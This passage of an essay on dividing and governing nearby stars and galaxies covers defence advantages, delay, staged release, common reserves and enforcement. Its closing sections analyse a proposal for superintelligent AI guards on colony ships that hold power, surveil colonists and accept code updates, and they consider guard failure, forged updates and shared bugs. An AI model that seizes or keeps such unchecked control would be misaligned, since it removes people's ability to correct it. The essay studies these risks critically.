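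Whoever settles a star might be able to keep it. Attackers have to send weapons across light-years without knowing what defences they will meet, while defenders can make repairs on the spot. Stone guesses that defenders would need only a fifth as much energy as attackers. This applies only once a colony has built a basic set of collectors, which might take about 20 years. Before then, attackers may have the advantage.

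Stone guesses that there is a 70% chance that competition on Earth will decide humanity's long-term future and a 30% chance that competition for the Sun will, which leaves almost nothing for the race to other stars. Nobody has evidence for figures this precise. One commenter doubts there would be a gap of even a year, because no country with the technology would wait that long to start. Another suspects that fast growth on Earth would settle the contest first.

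If Stone is even roughly right, a fair rule for the nearest stars is not enough, because a group that owned 97% of the Sun's output could win most races, and might win most auctions too if it could spend its wealth in them. Giving each person an equal share of the Sun's output would do more to keep the stars open to everyone than any rule about who may land where.

### The case for waiting

MacAskill would rather put off decisions about space than make them badly. It is hard to say how to count future people and digital minds, what to do about people who don't want a star, or how many systems to leave as nature reserves. He suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement, or agreeing now on limits that would take effect later, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. New laws and treaties could also make claims beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement.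 He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone expects to need it.

People who will live a long time lose very little by waiting. On Ord's figures, a century's delay would put a negligible part of the reachable universe out of reach, and none of the nearest stars, because gravity holds the Milky Way together while space expands between distant galaxies. But people who still die of old age would never get to go if they had to wait a century.

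Where countries can't wait, MacAskill recommends rules that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

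Temporary rules work better for launch permits than for colonies. A 19-year rule would expire before a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed was halfway to Alpha Centauri. If settlers have children there, the children will still have a right to stay after the agreement expires.

The main objection to waiting is that it favours whoever already has rockets. The United States leads by nearly every measure of space launch, including the number of launches and the mass it puts into orbit, according to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The speakers consider whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond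 with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the country to build the capability but hold back from using it.

The first users of orbits and radio frequencies have gained advantages that are hard to reverse, according to an article from Phenomenal World (2026). The US government shows little interest in waiting, judging by its November proclamation on settling space.

This is a good objection to a delay that covers only starships, because the leader could spend the time taking over the Sun. It is much weaker against a delay that also limits what anyone may take inside the Solar System. Without any delay, the country with the most rockets would win sooner. MacAskill himself expects the world will probably not choose to wait, so it makes sense to plan for something less than a complete ban.

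### Releasing the stars in stages

One compromise is to hand out some stars now and the rest later. In a space governance plan published alongside *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project raises the possibility of releasing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If the first release went badly, people could choose a better method for the next.

The schedule would eventually have to speed up. If each release came ten times as far in the future as the one before, the last tenth would come after ten billion years. At today's rate of loss, more than four fifths of the reachable galaxies would be out of range by then.

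An online critic of the plan, who worries that it would create a permanent underclass, proposes releasing space in shells instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now. Some later competition or civic process would determine who got the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years, and so on outwards.

The critic's order uses the least tested method on the stars that people are most likely to fight over. It sounds cautious because it starts with the first shell, which has only about 7.5 million stars on the rough model used earlier, or less than a hundredth of 1% of the galaxy. But that is one star for every 1,100 people, and the next shell has about 37 million. People would have to divide the scarcest stars before they had any experience of dividing stars.

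It could also defeat the critic's purpose. The owners of the first shell would hold every convenient base between Earth and the later shells, so they would start the next competition with a large advantage.

The reverse order would release distant galaxies first and the nearest stars last. It has several things in its favour.

- Distant galaxies are abundant, so everyone could have a generous share without anyone else noticing the loss.
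- They are the only part of the supply that is slipping out of reach, while the near stars will still be there in a million years.
- Ships don't need the near stars as stepping stones. Sandberg and a colleague, Stuart Armstrong, had earlier outlined how a small fraction of one solar system's resources could send probes to every reachable galaxy.

The biggest problem is that mistakes far away are the hardest to correct. If a ship bound for another galaxy carried bad instructions, nobody could send new ones that would arrive much before it did. So people should separate claims from launches. Governments could simply record everyone's claim to distant galaxies in a register now, and let the first ships leave much later.

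The reverse order also disadvantages people who would die before the near stars are released. If ageing still killed people, places on the first scientific voyages could go to those who couldn't wait, as with visits to Machu Picchu. Later releases would also need the rule that copies share the original person's claim.

### Keeping the nearest stars in common

People might also decide never to hand out the nearest stars. The 371 stars within 33 light-years are about four billionths of those in the Milky Way, so keeping them in common would hardly reduce anyone's share.

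Some uses of the nearest stars could benefit everyone. Astronomers measure the distance to a star from how much it seems to shift as Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. A telescope at Alpha Centauri would give them a baseline more than 100,000 times as long as the width of that orbit. A shared base there could refuel any ship on equal terms, so that no company or country controlled the route outwards. If any nearby planets had life, a reserve would protect it.

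Antarctica is the obvious model, since states froze their claims there before the land was worth much. Antarctic researchers go home after a season or a year, but a crew at Alpha Centauri would have a 40-year trip back, so any crewed base would probably become a settlement. Machines could run the telescopes and the refuelling station instead, at least until people had agreed on who could live there.

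Common ownership would not remove the strategic problem, because whoever ran the base would control the route. A treaty could limit the base to a few ships' worth of fuel and let every country inspect its equipment before launch. Keeping the nearest stars as a shared reserve would also disappoint people who dream of living around another star, though some of them could get homes there later by lottery or with tokens distributed equally. Opening a reserve to settlers later would be much easier than turning a settled system back into a reserve.

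### Holding a rule across light-years

All of these rules except first come, first served need someone to enforce them. Kevin Kohler, cited in Forethought's proposal for guards on every ship, observes that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as between England and Australia in the 19th century. A message from Alpha Centauri takes 16 times as long, so rules may be harder to enforce from Earth.

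Suppose settlers four light-years away seize a system that belongs to someone else. Earth finds out four years later, and a force travelling at half the speed of light takes another eight years to arrive. If Jordan Stone's figure of 20 years to build a strong defence is about right, the force would probably arrive in time, 12 years after the seizure. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would arrive after 44 years, which is too late. For a system 30 light-years away, even the faster force would arrive 90 years after the seizure. Punishment might therefore work at the very nearest stars and almost nowhere else.

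Enforcement is easier at the start of the journey. Inspectors could check ships before they left, and governments could deny power to any laser pushing an unauthorised ship. These measures would control the first generation of ships but not the ones that colonies later built.

The Forethought proposal, published in August 2026, is meant to cover those too. Every ship would carry a superintelligent AI, which the proposal calls a *nightwatchman* after the minimal state that Nozick defended.

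1. The guard stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It watches heavy industry and any new AI systems that could threaten its control.
2. It enforces a short code that bans seizing other people's property, creating suffering on an enormous scale, and experiments that could destroy whole regions of space.
3. It stops ships from leaving unless they carry a copy of the guard and obey any rules against racing.
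4. It accepts changes to the code from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone.

Colonists would govern themselves in everything else. Slow ships that could not reproduce would not need a guard, so scientific probes of this kind could leave for the nearest stars while people were still designing the guard.

The guards would have to be extremely reliable. If each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of any failure in the 336 nearest systems would be only 0.03%. With a guard at each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, about 100,000 would fail.

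Failures might not be independent, because identical guards would share any bug. Forethought suggests using different designs, but having more designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, then with one design there is a 1% chance that every guard fails. With ten, there is almost no chance that they all fail, but about a 10% chance that at least one design does. Ten designs are better for protecting property, because a theft in one system doesn't affect the others, but one design is better if a single failure could destroy everything.

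Writing the code may be as hard as building the guards. Comments on the AI Futures Project's plan quote the Project's admission that even advanced AI might need to think hard about where to draw the lines around torture and slavery. People will find ways around a code that bans too little, but one that bans too much could stop colonies from ever correcting humanity's moral mistakes. For example, a code written in 1700 by the most respected lawyers in Europe might have protected slavery, since many of them saw nothing wrong with it, and nobody could have overpowered the guards enforcing it.

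Letting people change the code reduces this danger but creates another, since anyone who could forge an update would control every colony. Updates also couldn't travel faster than light, so a colony 1,000 light-years away would live under rules at least 1,000 years old. Forethought suggests that guards could switch themselves off once all the reachable stars were settled and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. That would end the surveillance, but only after billions of years.

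Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without proof that the guards would enforce only the short code. That seems the right requirement, but no one can meet it yet. The nearest stars would be a sensible place to try the guards first, on machines rather than people, because Earth would hear about a fault within 33 years. But even a century without trouble in 336 systems would rule out only common faults, and a fault that occurs in one system in a billion would almost certainly not show up.
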